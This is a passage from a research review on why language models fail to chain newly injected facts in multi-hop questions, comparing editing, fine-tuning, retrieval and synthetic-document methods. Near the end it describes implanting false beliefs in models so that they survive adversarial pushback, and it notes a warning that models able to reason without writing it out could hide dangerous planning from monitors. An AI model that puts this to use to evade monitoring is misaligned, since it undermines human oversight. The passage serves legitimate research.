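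Shi also applied LEGIBLE to facts that Qwen2.5 already knew, by restoring the true first hop of each chain and training on it again. This added no information, yet accuracy on the original chains rose from 54% to 67%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 46%. Every version used the same worked examples and judge, so differences in answer format are unlikely to explain the gap. This suggests that an own-knowledge baseline is not an upper limit, because the model's old facts may also have badly formed bridges.

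LEGIBLE preserved only 46% to 66% of neighbouring facts, which is better than plain fine-tuning but much worse than AlphaEdit. It also requires access to the model's internal states, and its target depends on the model already having some information about the new object. If Hay were a newly invented person, "This is about Hay" would give an uninformative state, so success with real bridge entities does not show that the method could work for chains of two invented facts.

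### The rival remedies on the same questions

Other researchers have proposed remedies based on different explanations. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes LRSD, which trains a model's middle layers to resemble its own later ones. Shi tested several of these remedies on the 213 first-hop-edit questions.

| Method | What it adds to fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
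|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | Practice questions from another model | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Self-distillation | Practice questions from the model itself | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| BRACE | Shared descriptions of the bridge | 36% | 37% | 36% |
| LRSD | Alignment with the model's later layers | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| LEGIBLE | Alignment with the entity's own representation | 71% | 62% | 63% |

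The table is the only comparison of all these methods under one protocol, but Shi, who produced it, also invented the winning method. Shi reimplemented self-distillation with only about five practice questions per edit and adapted BRACE from a setting where both facts were new.

### Explanation 1: too little practice in reasoning

CaKE and self-distillation are based on the idea that models learn to use a fact by training on examples that use it. To develop CaKE, Yao and colleagues studied unedited models that answered each hop of a question correctly but got the full question wrong. They looked for the bridge in the model's internal state at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

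They distinguished two kinds of failure. In the first, the model failed a question but could use the same bridge and second hop when a different question led to them. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge was detectable at the end of about 60% of these questions, but the correct answer was detectable in only 23%, which suggested that the signal was too weak. In the second, the model failed whichever way it reached the bridge, and the bridge was detectable at the end of only 18% of the questions. Strengthening the signal worked better for the first kind, and copying the bridge to the end of the question usually worked better for the second.

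CaKE's practice tasks target both problems using temporary facts that reveal nothing about the test. In one task, meant to teach that a person is now Japanese, Japan appears on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, and the model must give the page with that person's country. In another, three people wear clothes of different colours, and the model must give the citizenship of the one in green.

Yao and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the revised 3,000-case subset of MQuAKE was 25% with ordinary fine-tuning and 57% with CaKE. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 50% with ordinary fine-tuning and 63% with CaKE. Shi found much smaller gains on two-hop cases, from 67–71% to 73–75%, and no consistent gain on first-hop edits. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Yao and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning used the raw facts, while Shi's also included six paraphrases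 of each. Yao and colleagues also tested longer chains.

Gao and colleagues state the idea most strongly, calling a knowledge update a reasoning problem and not a memorization problem. Their method first has the model write multi-hop questions that need the new fact. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers them with a background story in its prompt. Another copy, the student, usually sees only the question and learns to match the teacher. The training minimizes

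D_KL(p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q)),

which measures how far the student's probabilities for a response r to question q differ from those of the teacher, which also sees the story c.

Their best evidence is a control with the same teacher and student, in which the student practised only on recall questions. On FictBio questions that required two or three new facts, Qwen3-32B answered 36.5% correctly after plain fine-tuning, 62.5% after recall practice and 71.9% after multi-hop practice. Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning therefore didn't require multi-hop practice. FictBio questions also tend to end in an injected object, so the remaining nine points may not reflect better use of a new bridge.

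PropMEND, a method that Liu, Durrett and Choi proposed in 2025, trains a second network to produce weight updates that carry over to related questions. Shi's comparison includes PropMEND's benchmark, where an invented subject is related to three real entities, but not PropMEND. LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on this benchmark from 8% to 34% for the standard questions and from 4% to 21% for questions outside the benchmark's training distribution. LEGIBLE involves no training on multi-hop questions, so such training is evidently not the only way to improve accuracy on them.

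The experiment with 450 practice chains is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Those models practised direct two-hop answers thousands of times, but the practice did not transfer to the other 243 chains. Practice may help a model use the facts it practises with, but there is little sign that it teaches a general skill.

### Explanation 2: the fact is in the wrong place or form

Several papers attribute the failure to a mismatch between layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* demonstrates such a mismatch in an eight-layer model trained from scratch on 40,000 symbolic facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question. The test combined these facts with facts from the other 95%.

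| First fact seen in two-hop training | Second fact seen in two-hop training | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The paper attributes the pattern to what the upper layers learn. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do this only for facts they have used this way before.

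Two interventions support this account. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially when the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal states instead of words. It rose further in the looped model, which runs its input through the same four layers twice, so the second pass can reuse lookups learned in the first. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, looped models scored 74% to 79% when only the second fact was missing from two-hop training, and 62% to 66% when both were.

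The pattern fits the results for invented facts well. Models have some success with fictional people and real languages, where only the first fact is new, but none when both facts are invented. The account explains less clearly why fine-tuned edits to a first hop do so much worse than the model's own facts. In the small model, success with a new first fact came only late in training, once the bridge had a similar internal form whichever fact led to it, and a short fine-tuning run may stop long before that.

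Dai and colleagues studied pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the facts they had trained on but answered only 5% to 18% of the chained questions. The researchers then copied the state at the head entity's name from one layer into another of the same model while it processed the same question. With the most effective layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%, a 2.2- to 6.2-fold improvement.

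Unlike Shi's replacement, this one adds nothing from outside, so it is better evidence that the fine-tuned model contains usable information that it fails to pass on. But the researchers chose the layers based on their results, so the scores are upper limits. Some questions are also poorly defined. One asks which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryos. Many proteins fit that description, but the answer key lists only one drug.

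Dai and colleagues also followed two facts through training. After the model memorized a fact, usable versions of it appeared in more and more layers. For one fact, the spread reached the layers that the two-hop question used, and the model began to answer correctly, but for the other, the spread stopped before reaching them. They suggest that training stalls because the loss is close to zero once the model can recite the fact.

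LRSD is based on this diagnosis, and it reportedly improved chaining in all four models tested and nearly doubled it on Qwen2.5. Shi found that it scored below plain fine-tuning on first-hop edits and destroyed most neighbouring facts. These results could both be right, because the two tests inject different kinds of fact. Shi explains that a model's later layers hold a representation suited to producing the name, which is the wrong target for a bridge entity.

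BRACE is motivated by a similar concern, that the model represents the bridge differently in each of its two facts. It attaches the same descriptions to the bridge in both facts to make the two representations converge. Shi measured little convergence. Across the layers that the second hop uses, the bridge's representation after BRACE was closer to the new entity than to the old one 42% to 48% of the time, no more often than after plain fine-tuning.

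### Explanation 3: no link between the bridge as output and as input

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, derive a mathematical result about the two roles of the bridge. A model that learns a → b and b → c from scratch gets no training signal that b as an output and b as an input are the same thing. They add examples of the form b → b, which they call an identity bridge.

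In the simplest version of the task, models of GPT-2's size went from failing completely on new two-hop questions to answering nearly all of them correctly. Accuracy fell as each subject took part in more chains. When the researchers kept only some of the b → b examples, accuracy fell roughly in line with the share kept, so each bridge apparently needs its own example.

They prove why this works in a much simpler model, which adds up a contribution from each token in the question:

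f(X) = (Σₜ E_{xₜ}) W_proj

E_{xₜ} is the vector for the token at position t, and W_proj converts the sum into a score for every possible answer. For a question with subject a and relations r₁ and r₂, the relations only raise the scores of answers of the right type, so the preference for the particular answer c has to come from a. Training on a → b makes the vector for a raise the score of b. With the identity examples, the vector for b has to raise the scores of both b and c. Gradient descent is biased towards solutions in which related tokens share structure, so the vector for a comes to raise the score of c as well. Lin and colleagues prove that, in the simplest task and with many entities, the correct answer then scores above every wrong one. Without the identity examples, it does not.

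In this solution, the model has formed a direct link from a to c, although no training text paired them. It does no second lookup. If larger models do the same, a correct answer still shows that the model combined the two facts, but during training rather than while answering.

Lin and colleagues looked for such links in pretrained models that they fine-tuned on single facts. They gave the models prompts that left out the first relation, such as asking in which city a novel was born instead of in which city its author was born. When a model had learned to answer the full question, the correct city also became more likely after the shortened prompt. This is consistent with a direct link, but a model that fills in the missing "author" would show the same effect.

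The lack of an identity bridge is also a doubtful explanation for failures in large models. Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining already teaches those models to copy and repeat names, which amounts to an identity mapping. Yet the pretrained models that learned about Russ and Hay still failed.

### Explanation 4: too little exposure in pretraining

Karmim and colleagues argue that a model can directly combine facts about an entity only after seeing that entity in combined facts during pretraining. In their small models, adding only statements that named the bridge left accuracy at 2%. Adding statements that omitted the bridge raised accuracy to 54% when they were written as ordinary sentences and to 71% when they were in a database-like format.

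However, the statements that worked contain the combined fact itself, so the model may have simply recalled some of the correct answers about those people. Its failure with people who appeared only in separate facts is more informative, because it still recalled 82% of their single facts with the best mixture of training material. Repeating the experiments with a Llama-style design gave the same pattern.

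Karmim and colleagues call exposure a necessary condition, but the partial success with half-invented chains narrows that claim. In those chains, only the bridge was familiar, whereas in the small models' failed chains neither the head nor the bridge had appeared in combined facts, so exposure to the bridge may be what matters. LEGIBLE reached 49% on half-invented chains, which shows that a different training objective can make up for much of the missing practice with the head entity. Karmim and colleagues tested only changes to the data and leave open whether other objectives could help.

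### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All the explanations are compatible with a model that can recite a new fact but does not store the bridge in a form that the next lookup can use. They also fit the success of chain of thought, since writing the bridge out turns it into ordinary input. In experiments by Yao, Dai and Shi, moving or replacing internal states in pretrained models improved direct answers, which is good evidence that missing knowledge is not the main problem.

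The explanations for the missing second hop imply different fixes. If models lack practice, CaKE and self-distillation should help most with first-hop edits, but in Shi's comparison they barely help with these. If the fact only needs to move from later layers to earlier ones, LRSD should work at least as well as LEGIBLE. Shi's results favour the explanation that the problem is the form of the bridge. Even after plain fine-tuning, CaKE or the loss that rewards predicting the bridge's name, models answered 36% to 45% of questions correctly when the bridge mostly resembled the new entity, and 14% to 24% when it did not. Consistent with this, AlphaEdit produces bridges that resemble the new entity more often than plain fine-tuning does, and models edited with it answer more first-hop-edit questions correctly.

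The papers disagree more sharply about whether a correct answer involves two steps at all. Lin and colleagues find a direct link between subject and answer, and cite work in which the answer became detectable in earlier layers than the bridge. Shi's evidence suggests that the bridge does matter. In a model trained with LEGIBLE's loss, putting the old entity back into the bridge cut accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%, which should not happen if the model does not use the bridge. Both findings could be correct for different models, or for different questions in the same model.

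| Explanation | Models in the main experiments | Facts in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Too little practice (Yao and colleagues; Gao and colleagues) | Pretrained, 7–70 billion parameters | Edits to real facts, some with invented people |
| Upper layers cannot look up the second fact (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*) | Eight layers, trained from scratch | Symbols, with a check on Wikidata text |
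| Fact stored in the wrong layers (Dai and colleagues) | Pretrained, 1–8 billion parameters | Biomedical and academic facts |
| No identity mapping (Lin and colleagues) | A one-layer model for the proofs, GPT-2-sized models for most experiments | Symbols, with a check on real facts |
| Too little exposure (Karmim and colleagues) | 124–774 million parameters, trained from scratch | Invented biographies |
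| Bridge lacks the entity's representation (Shi) | Pretrained, mostly 7–14 billion parameters | Edits to real facts and facts about invented people |

Researchers fully control the small models' training data, but these models lack the varied pretraining that may let larger models reuse a familiar bridge. The large models are closer to practical use, but nobody knows exactly which combined facts they have already seen. Only Shi's paper reports results for LEGIBLE, including its advantage over the rival remedies. The basic failure has much broader support, since Balesni, Dai and Shi each found it in pretrained models with different facts and training recipes.

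## Results when the facts are in the prompt, looked up or reasoned through aloud

A model that cannot use a fact injected into its weights can often use the same fact when it appears in the text it is reading. A developer can add the fact to the prompt, have a separate program look it up, or let the model write out the intermediate answer before the final one. These systems usually answer far more multi-hop questions than edited or fine-tuned models do, but their scores are weaker evidence of what the weights have learned.

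### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

ImplicitHop compares the two places directly. Detkov and colleagues built its chains from 30 Wikidata relations that allow only one object, such as director, father and birth year, with 200 chains of each length from one hop to six. They switched the models' reasoning off and asked for direct answers under three conditions:

- **Prompt only.** The prompt contained the chain's facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains.
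- **Memory only.** The prompt contained no supporting facts, and a chain counted only if the model could answer each of its hops separately.
- **Both.** The prompt contained the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoys.

With the facts in the prompt, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, the three models with detailed results, followed every two-hop chain and at least 94% of three-hop chains. They followed only 37% to 64% of two-hop chains from memory. Even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell quickly on longer chains. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six.

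The memory condition tests facts from pretraining, not injected facts, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse a model does when a developer puts a new fact in its weights instead of in the prompt. The prompt condition is also easier than most uses of a new fact. If a prompt states only that Rishi Sunak is Prime Minister, the model still has to recall whom he married. ImplicitHop has no condition with one hop in the prompt and the other in memory, so the perfect two-hop score in its prompt condition probably overstates how well a model would do if only the new fact were added to the prompt.

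When models could draw on both the prompt and memory, accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% from the prompt alone and 2% to 6% from memory alone. The models may have combined the two sources, but real names also allow shortcuts that invented names rule out, such as favouring the answer that fits the head entity's country or century.

Detkov and colleagues also tested the models on random networks of 50 to 60 nodes, with every link listed in the prompt. The same three models named a direct neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. With an average of three links per node, roughly one node in seven is two links away, so the lowest scores are no better than a random pick. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. The task is probably harder than following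 a Wikidata chain, where the question names each relation and each relation leads to one object, because the links in these networks have no labels and most nodes have several.

Success with facts in the prompt also depends on the model. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two invented facts directly when both were in the prompt. But the newly pretrained models in *Physics of Language Models* could not do this reliably even with three short chains, and changing the wording or answer format did not help.

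### How lookup methods work

Putting every new fact in the prompt becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. Zhong, Lu and colleagues tested two methods that do this on the 6,334-case version of MQuAKE, and both ran out of memory in every setting but one. In that setting, with Mistral 7B and 100 edited cases, the in-prompt method scored 9%, while their own method, GWalk, scored 56%. GWalk keeps the facts outside the prompt and looks up only those that seem relevant.

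One of the examples that Xu and colleagues use shows the steps. The question is which continent Celine Dion's country of citizenship belongs to, and the edit moves Canada from North America to Europe. MeLLo, the method that Zhong and colleagues proposed with MQuAKE, would handle it as follows:

1. Before any question arrives, MeLLo turns the edit into a sentence, "Canada is located in Europe", and a search model indexes it by meaning.
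2. The language model, following worked examples, writes a first subquestion about Dion's citizenship and drafts the answer "Canada" from memory.
3. The search model returns the stored sentence closest to the subquestion. If this is the sentence about Canada's continent, it doesn't contradict the draft, so the language model keeps "Canada".
4. The language model asks itself which continent Canada is in and drafts "North America". The search model returns the edit, which contradicts the draft, so the answer becomes "Europe".

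A targeted weight edit about Canada would often fail here, because the question never names Canada. MeLLo avoids this problem because its second subquestion names the country.

GWalk stores the edit as a triple, (Canada, continent, Europe), in a graph that contains only edited facts. The language model first reduces the question to a subject, "Celine Dion", and a list of relations, "citizenship" and "continent". GWalk then looks in the graph for a citizenship link from Dion and finds none, so the language model answers that step from memory. Its answer, "Canada", becomes the subject of the next step. The graph does contain a continent link from Canada, so GWalk takes "Europe" from it without having the language model compare that with its own answer.

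GWalk accepts a match only if the names and relations are similar enough, whereas MeLLo always retrieves the closest sentence and relies on the language model to ignore irrelevant ones. This probably helps explain why, with Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, GWalk answered 63% of the unedited questions correctly and MeLLo 25%. A correct answer key also raised GWalk's score much more than MeLLo's.

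### MeLLo's results

When Zhong and colleagues introduced MeLLo in 2023, it greatly outperformed the weight edits they tested. The scores below use the any-wording rule.

| Model with MeLLo | MQuAKE-CF, one case's edits stored | MQuAKE-CF, all 3,000 | MQuAKE-T, one case's edit stored | MQuAKE-T, all 1,868 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.7% | 10.0% | 84.4% | 51.3% |
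| GPT-3.5 | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

On the counterfactual questions, MeLLo roughly tripled GPT-J's scores after MEMIT edits, without any training.

Retrieval explains much of the decline on larger stores. MeLLo found every edit in 88% of cases with the small store, but in only 60% with the large one. If all of GPT-3.5's correct answers came from those cases, the model did only slightly worse on them with the large store, answering 52% correctly instead of 59%.

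These scores are mainly of historical interest, because newer models follow instructions far better and newer search systems make fewer mistakes. They also come from a benchmark where many chains end in an injected object, which a lookup method can return without further reasoning.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning on recent events

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses real events from 2024 as the new facts, which happened after the training data of the three tested models ends. The researchers collected descriptions of the events from Wikipedia and used two language models to write more than 10,000 four-option questions about them.

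They gave the models the new information in three ways. The first was continued training on the raw text, and the second was training on questions and answers. In the third, a search program found the 20 passages most similar to each question, and a second model chose four of them for the prompt.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
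| Training on the text | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Training on questions | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Retrieval more than doubled accuracy, while training on the text barely improved it. Training on questions raised accuracy further still, but it had an advantage on this test. For each 200-token passage, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions. Questions written from the same short passage will often cover the same fact, so the models trained this way may have seen some of the answers. They also learned the multiple-choice format, with a new output layer made for it.

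The low scores after training on the text are ambiguous too. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on the multi-hop questions but did not ask separate recall questions, so the models may never have learned the events. Some questions may also need only one fact, because each comes from a single passage. The experiment is good evidence that retrieval helps models answer questions about recent events, but much weaker evidence about how well any of the methods supports chaining facts.

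### MIRAGE and the NEXUS questions

Xu and colleagues released a benchmark, NEXUS, and a lookup method, MIRAGE, in November 2026. NEXUS combines edits that contradict the model's memory with facts about invented countries. About 60% of its questions have two hops, 30% have three and 10% have four.

MIRAGE splits a question into subquestions and retrieves evidence for each one. The language model answers the subquestion and judges whether the answer is relevant to it. If not, the model estimates the probability that the answer is true. If the estimate is at least 50%, MIRAGE uses the model's memory. Otherwise, it answers again from the retrieved text.

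Xu and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that high confidence indicates a conflict between memory and a new fact. But when the two conflict, memory is the outdated source. If the rule applied to the question about Canada's continent, it would restore the old answer, "North America". The rule makes more sense for steps that no edit affects, where the search has returned something irrelevant and the model can already answer correctly from memory.

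Another part of MIRAGE repairs faulty reasoning steps, and it appears to matter more than the rule about sources. With GPT-3.5 and one case's edits stored, the rival method PokeMQA scored 61.3% on MQuAKE. Adding only the repairs raised this to 67.9%, adding only the rule to 64.0%, and adding both to 68.4%. On NEXUS, the two parts helped about equally.

MIRAGE's advantage almost disappears when the store is large, as the results for GPT-4o show.

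| Benchmark and edits stored | PokeMQA | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, one case | 63.7% | 78.3% |
| MQuAKE, all cases | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| NEXUS, one case | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| NEXUS, all cases | 38.7% | 40.7% |

The paper compares MIRAGE with MeLLo only on Llama 2, on the mistaken grounds that MeLLo needs access to the model's weights. Zhong and colleagues ran MeLLo on GPT-3.5 without that access. MIRAGE's gains on GPT-4o are therefore measured against only one other method.

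The NEXUS scores are also hard to interpret as a test of new facts. Xu and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for both kinds of question. Their facts about invented countries usually come at the end of the chain, so the system can copy the answer from the store.

### What a correct answer shows about the weights

When a lookup system correctly answers a multi-hop question whose first hop has been edited, the system as a whole has used the new fact, but the fact is not stored in the model's weights, which have not changed. If the developer deletes the entry for Canada, the model will again answer that Canada is in North America. Zhong and colleagues count this as an advantage, since developers can easily add and remove facts without damaging the model's other knowledge.

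A good lookup score may be all that matters to someone who wants a search assistant to give current answers, but it doesn't measure whether training has changed what a model knows. Looked-up and learned facts are easy to confuse in a system that combines fine-tuning with retrieval, so the tester can ask the same chained questions with the retrieval store switched on and off. Answers that are still correct with the store off must come from the weights, while those that are no longer correct depended on the lookup.

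### Direct answers by newer models

Greenblatt tested models on facts they learned in pretraining, with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. At four hops, every model was at or near chance.

The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts that end with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without it, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%.

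Besides choosing questions that are hard to guess, Greenblatt took three precautions against other explanations:

- **Knowledge.** Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Missing facts and badly written questions therefore account for few of its failures.
- **Shortcuts.** The questions link unrelated subjects, such as a composer's age and a US state, which few texts would mention together.
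- **Hidden reasoning.** A model had to give the answer at once. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt started its reply for it, limited the output to 20 tokens and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong.

The last precaution is the least certain, because the service that supplied the model could have failed to report some reasoning. Greenblatt put the chance that this had significantly inflated Gemini's score at a little under 10%. The near-chance results at four hops are some evidence against it, since unreported reasoning should have raised them.

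OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from later in 2026, appears to go further. In a small informal test, it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had to identify the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Successive versions of the question described the city less and less directly.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
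|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The rest of the question stays the same, so the falling scores show how much each added step reduces accuracy. The percentages come from 20 to 50 attempts at each version, and repeated attempts at one question are weak evidence about performance on others. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. The interface reported no reasoning on any attempt.

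One possible reason is the model's design. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*), and looping greatly improved chaining in the small symbolic experiments. Models also reason better without chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026).

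Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends Greenblatt's work to 43 benchmarks. It estimates how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time without writing out its reasoning. The benchmarks test many more skills than chaining facts, so a longer time horizon doesn't guarantee a better multi-hop score.

All these measurements use facts from pretraining or general problem-solving tasks, so they don't show whether a newer model can use a recently injected fact equally well. Testers still can't reuse an older model's baseline, though. If accuracy on facts the model already knows has risen from 10% in the older model to 60% in the newer one, a score of 30% after an edit is a clear shortfall, even though it would look like a success against the old baseline.

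### Does a direct-answer failure matter if models reason aloud?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can often search for information too. A developer could reasonably object that requiring direct answers tests models under a restriction that users never impose. The evidence supports this objection. Models that completely fail to combine two invented facts when answering directly can combine them well with chain of thought. Zhong and colleagues found that, for the real updates in MQuAKE-T, writing out the steps greatly helped edited models that struggled to use the same facts internally. If the aim is an assistant that answers questions correctly, the score with reasoning switched on is more relevant.

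However, a model can write out the right steps only if it identifies the new fact as relevant. A multi-hop question states what to look up, but an ordinary request, such as one for a state dinner's guest list, may not.

Models sometimes skip the steps even when the question spells them out. Xu and colleagues found that the most common structural error, at 42.3%, was answering immediately without splitting the question. In the Celine Dion example, the baseline system answered "North America" without using the new fact in its store, probably because the model treated the question as too easy to need a lookup.

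Letting a model write out its steps can also hide whether it has absorbed the new fact, because once it has written the intermediate answer, only a single-hop question remains. A model that can merely recite the fact can therefore pass, and so can an unchanged model with the fact in its prompt.

The difference between reciting a fact and having absorbed it matters more as models get better at answering directly. Redwood Research warns that developers and monitoring systems could miss dangerous planning if models can do much of their reasoning without writing it out. Scoring only the written reasoning would not show whether a model can use an injected fact this way, but testing the same chains with both written reasoning and direct answers would.

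## Facts taught through many documents, and tests of use other than fact chains

A fact chain tests one specified use of a new fact, usually after the model has learned it from a single sentence and perhaps some paraphrases. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of documents that treat a claim as true. Researchers who use this method also test for broader effects, such as changes in the code the model writes or the estimates it makes. These tests are closer to ordinary use than a fact chain is, but their scores are harder to interpret.

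### How the documents teach a claim

Slocum and colleagues mostly taught Llama 3.3 70B one false claim at a time, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents based on a description of a world where the claim is true. The description includes background, supporting evidence and possible consequences. It can also specify details that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. The researchers trained Llama on these documents, which average about 500 tokens each and total about 20 million, together with 40,000 web pages. The training adjusted only a small set of weights added to the model.

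Models usually started to adopt a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Clear statements of the claim and consistency with the description mattered much more than realism. Even when every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only belief in the least plausible claims weakened.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use far less text. Their benchmark, DocTER, uses press releases that ChatGPT wrote about false facts, such as Manila being the twin city of Lyon. The releases average about 370 tokens. The test includes 583 multi-hop questions, so it combines documents with fact chains. Editing methods did worse with the documents than with the facts as triples. Even the best method, which puts the new information in the prompt, had a success rate about 10 percentage points lower with documents, and the gap was similar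 on the multi-hop questions.

### Three tests of generality

Slocum and colleagues ask whether a model uses a claim when the question does not mention it. For the cake claim, the three tests work as follows:

- **Downstream tasks** give the model a job in which the claim matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
- **Causal implications** ask about something the claim would affect, such as safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries.
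- **Fermi estimates** ask for a rough calculation. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

The researchers tested 24 claims of four kinds. They compared document training with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one.

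| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

On downstream tasks, models trained on documents and models with a system prompt both used the subtle claims and the false events at high rates, but did less well with the egregious claims. Both also applied the claims in the other two tests. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The results for events after the cutoff are weak evidence for any method, because the unedited model often favoured the false version too. The real events were surprising, so a story without them seemed more likely.

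AlphaEdit's failure is consistent with its good results on first-hop edits, because it was designed to replace one object with another, while these claims are whole stories. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences and fit each one to AlphaEdit's format. Some of the subjects and objects were long phrases, which the method handles badly. Making more edits per claim did not reliably help.

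### Does the model stand by the claim?

Tests under pressure distinguish document training from a system prompt, which the three generality tests do not do well. When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, belief in the injected facts fell only slightly in models trained on documents but much more in models given a system prompt. Models trained on documents also usually kept to their claims when a second model argued against them over four turns, whereas models with a system prompt often abandoned theirs.

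The egregious claims were the main exception. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model can therefore pass a test of use without consistently treating the claim as true.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. An ordinary probe classified most implanted claims as true, except the most egregious, whether they were implanted through document training or a system prompt. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model that had learned 20 false and 20 true facts from documents. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all five false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model may not disbelieve a claim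 just because a probe can detect a difference. For example, a probe could pick up on the documents' unusually frequent use of words such as "surprising".

### What the judge counts

A question about a bakery's maintenance budget has no single expected answer to check for, unlike the MQuAKE example, where the answer is "Akshata Murty". Slocum and colleagues therefore have Claude 4 Sonnet compare each response with descriptions of the true and false worlds, and they drop responses it labels ambiguous.

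The judge's instructions differ between tests. For causal implications, a response that mentions no false detail normally counts as agreeing with the truth. For Fermi estimates, a response that mentions neither the true nor the false details counts as ambiguous. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 30 give the false temperature of 450 °F, 10 give the true 350 °F and 60 give no temperature. The first rule produces a belief rate of 30%, while the second produces 75% because it excludes the 60 ambiguous responses. The two rates are not comparable unless the tester also reports how many responses were excluded.

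The Fermi rule also rewards mentioning the claim more than using it. For the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, the researchers asked for the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The model with a system prompt mentioned the claim and estimated $23.0 million, while the model edited with AlphaEdit didn't use it and estimated $23.4 million. The model trained on documents estimated $66 million and cited several invented studies, but took none of the numbers in its calculation from them. These are single examples, but they show that a response can mention the claim without it visibly affecting the estimate.

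Some claims allow a question with an exact answer. For example, a tester could ask a model that has learned the cake claim what temperature to set on an oven marked in Celsius. The answer is about 232 °C, so the tester can score the response without a judge.

In all three generality tests, the model can write at length, so it can state the claim before using it. The results are therefore more comparable to multi-hop scores with chain of thought than to scores for direct answers.

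### When the documents state the consequences

Document training has a serious leakage problem, because the description of the false world deliberately includes consequences. In the description for the Fibonacci claim, trading firms have built the effect into their algorithms, and one hedge fund has improved its predictions by 23%. One of the downstream tasks is to improve a trading algorithm. When asked in a causal question whether finance students should study psychology, the trained model recommended it and cited the hedge fund's 23% improvement. The model may have reasoned from the claim or repeated what it had read.

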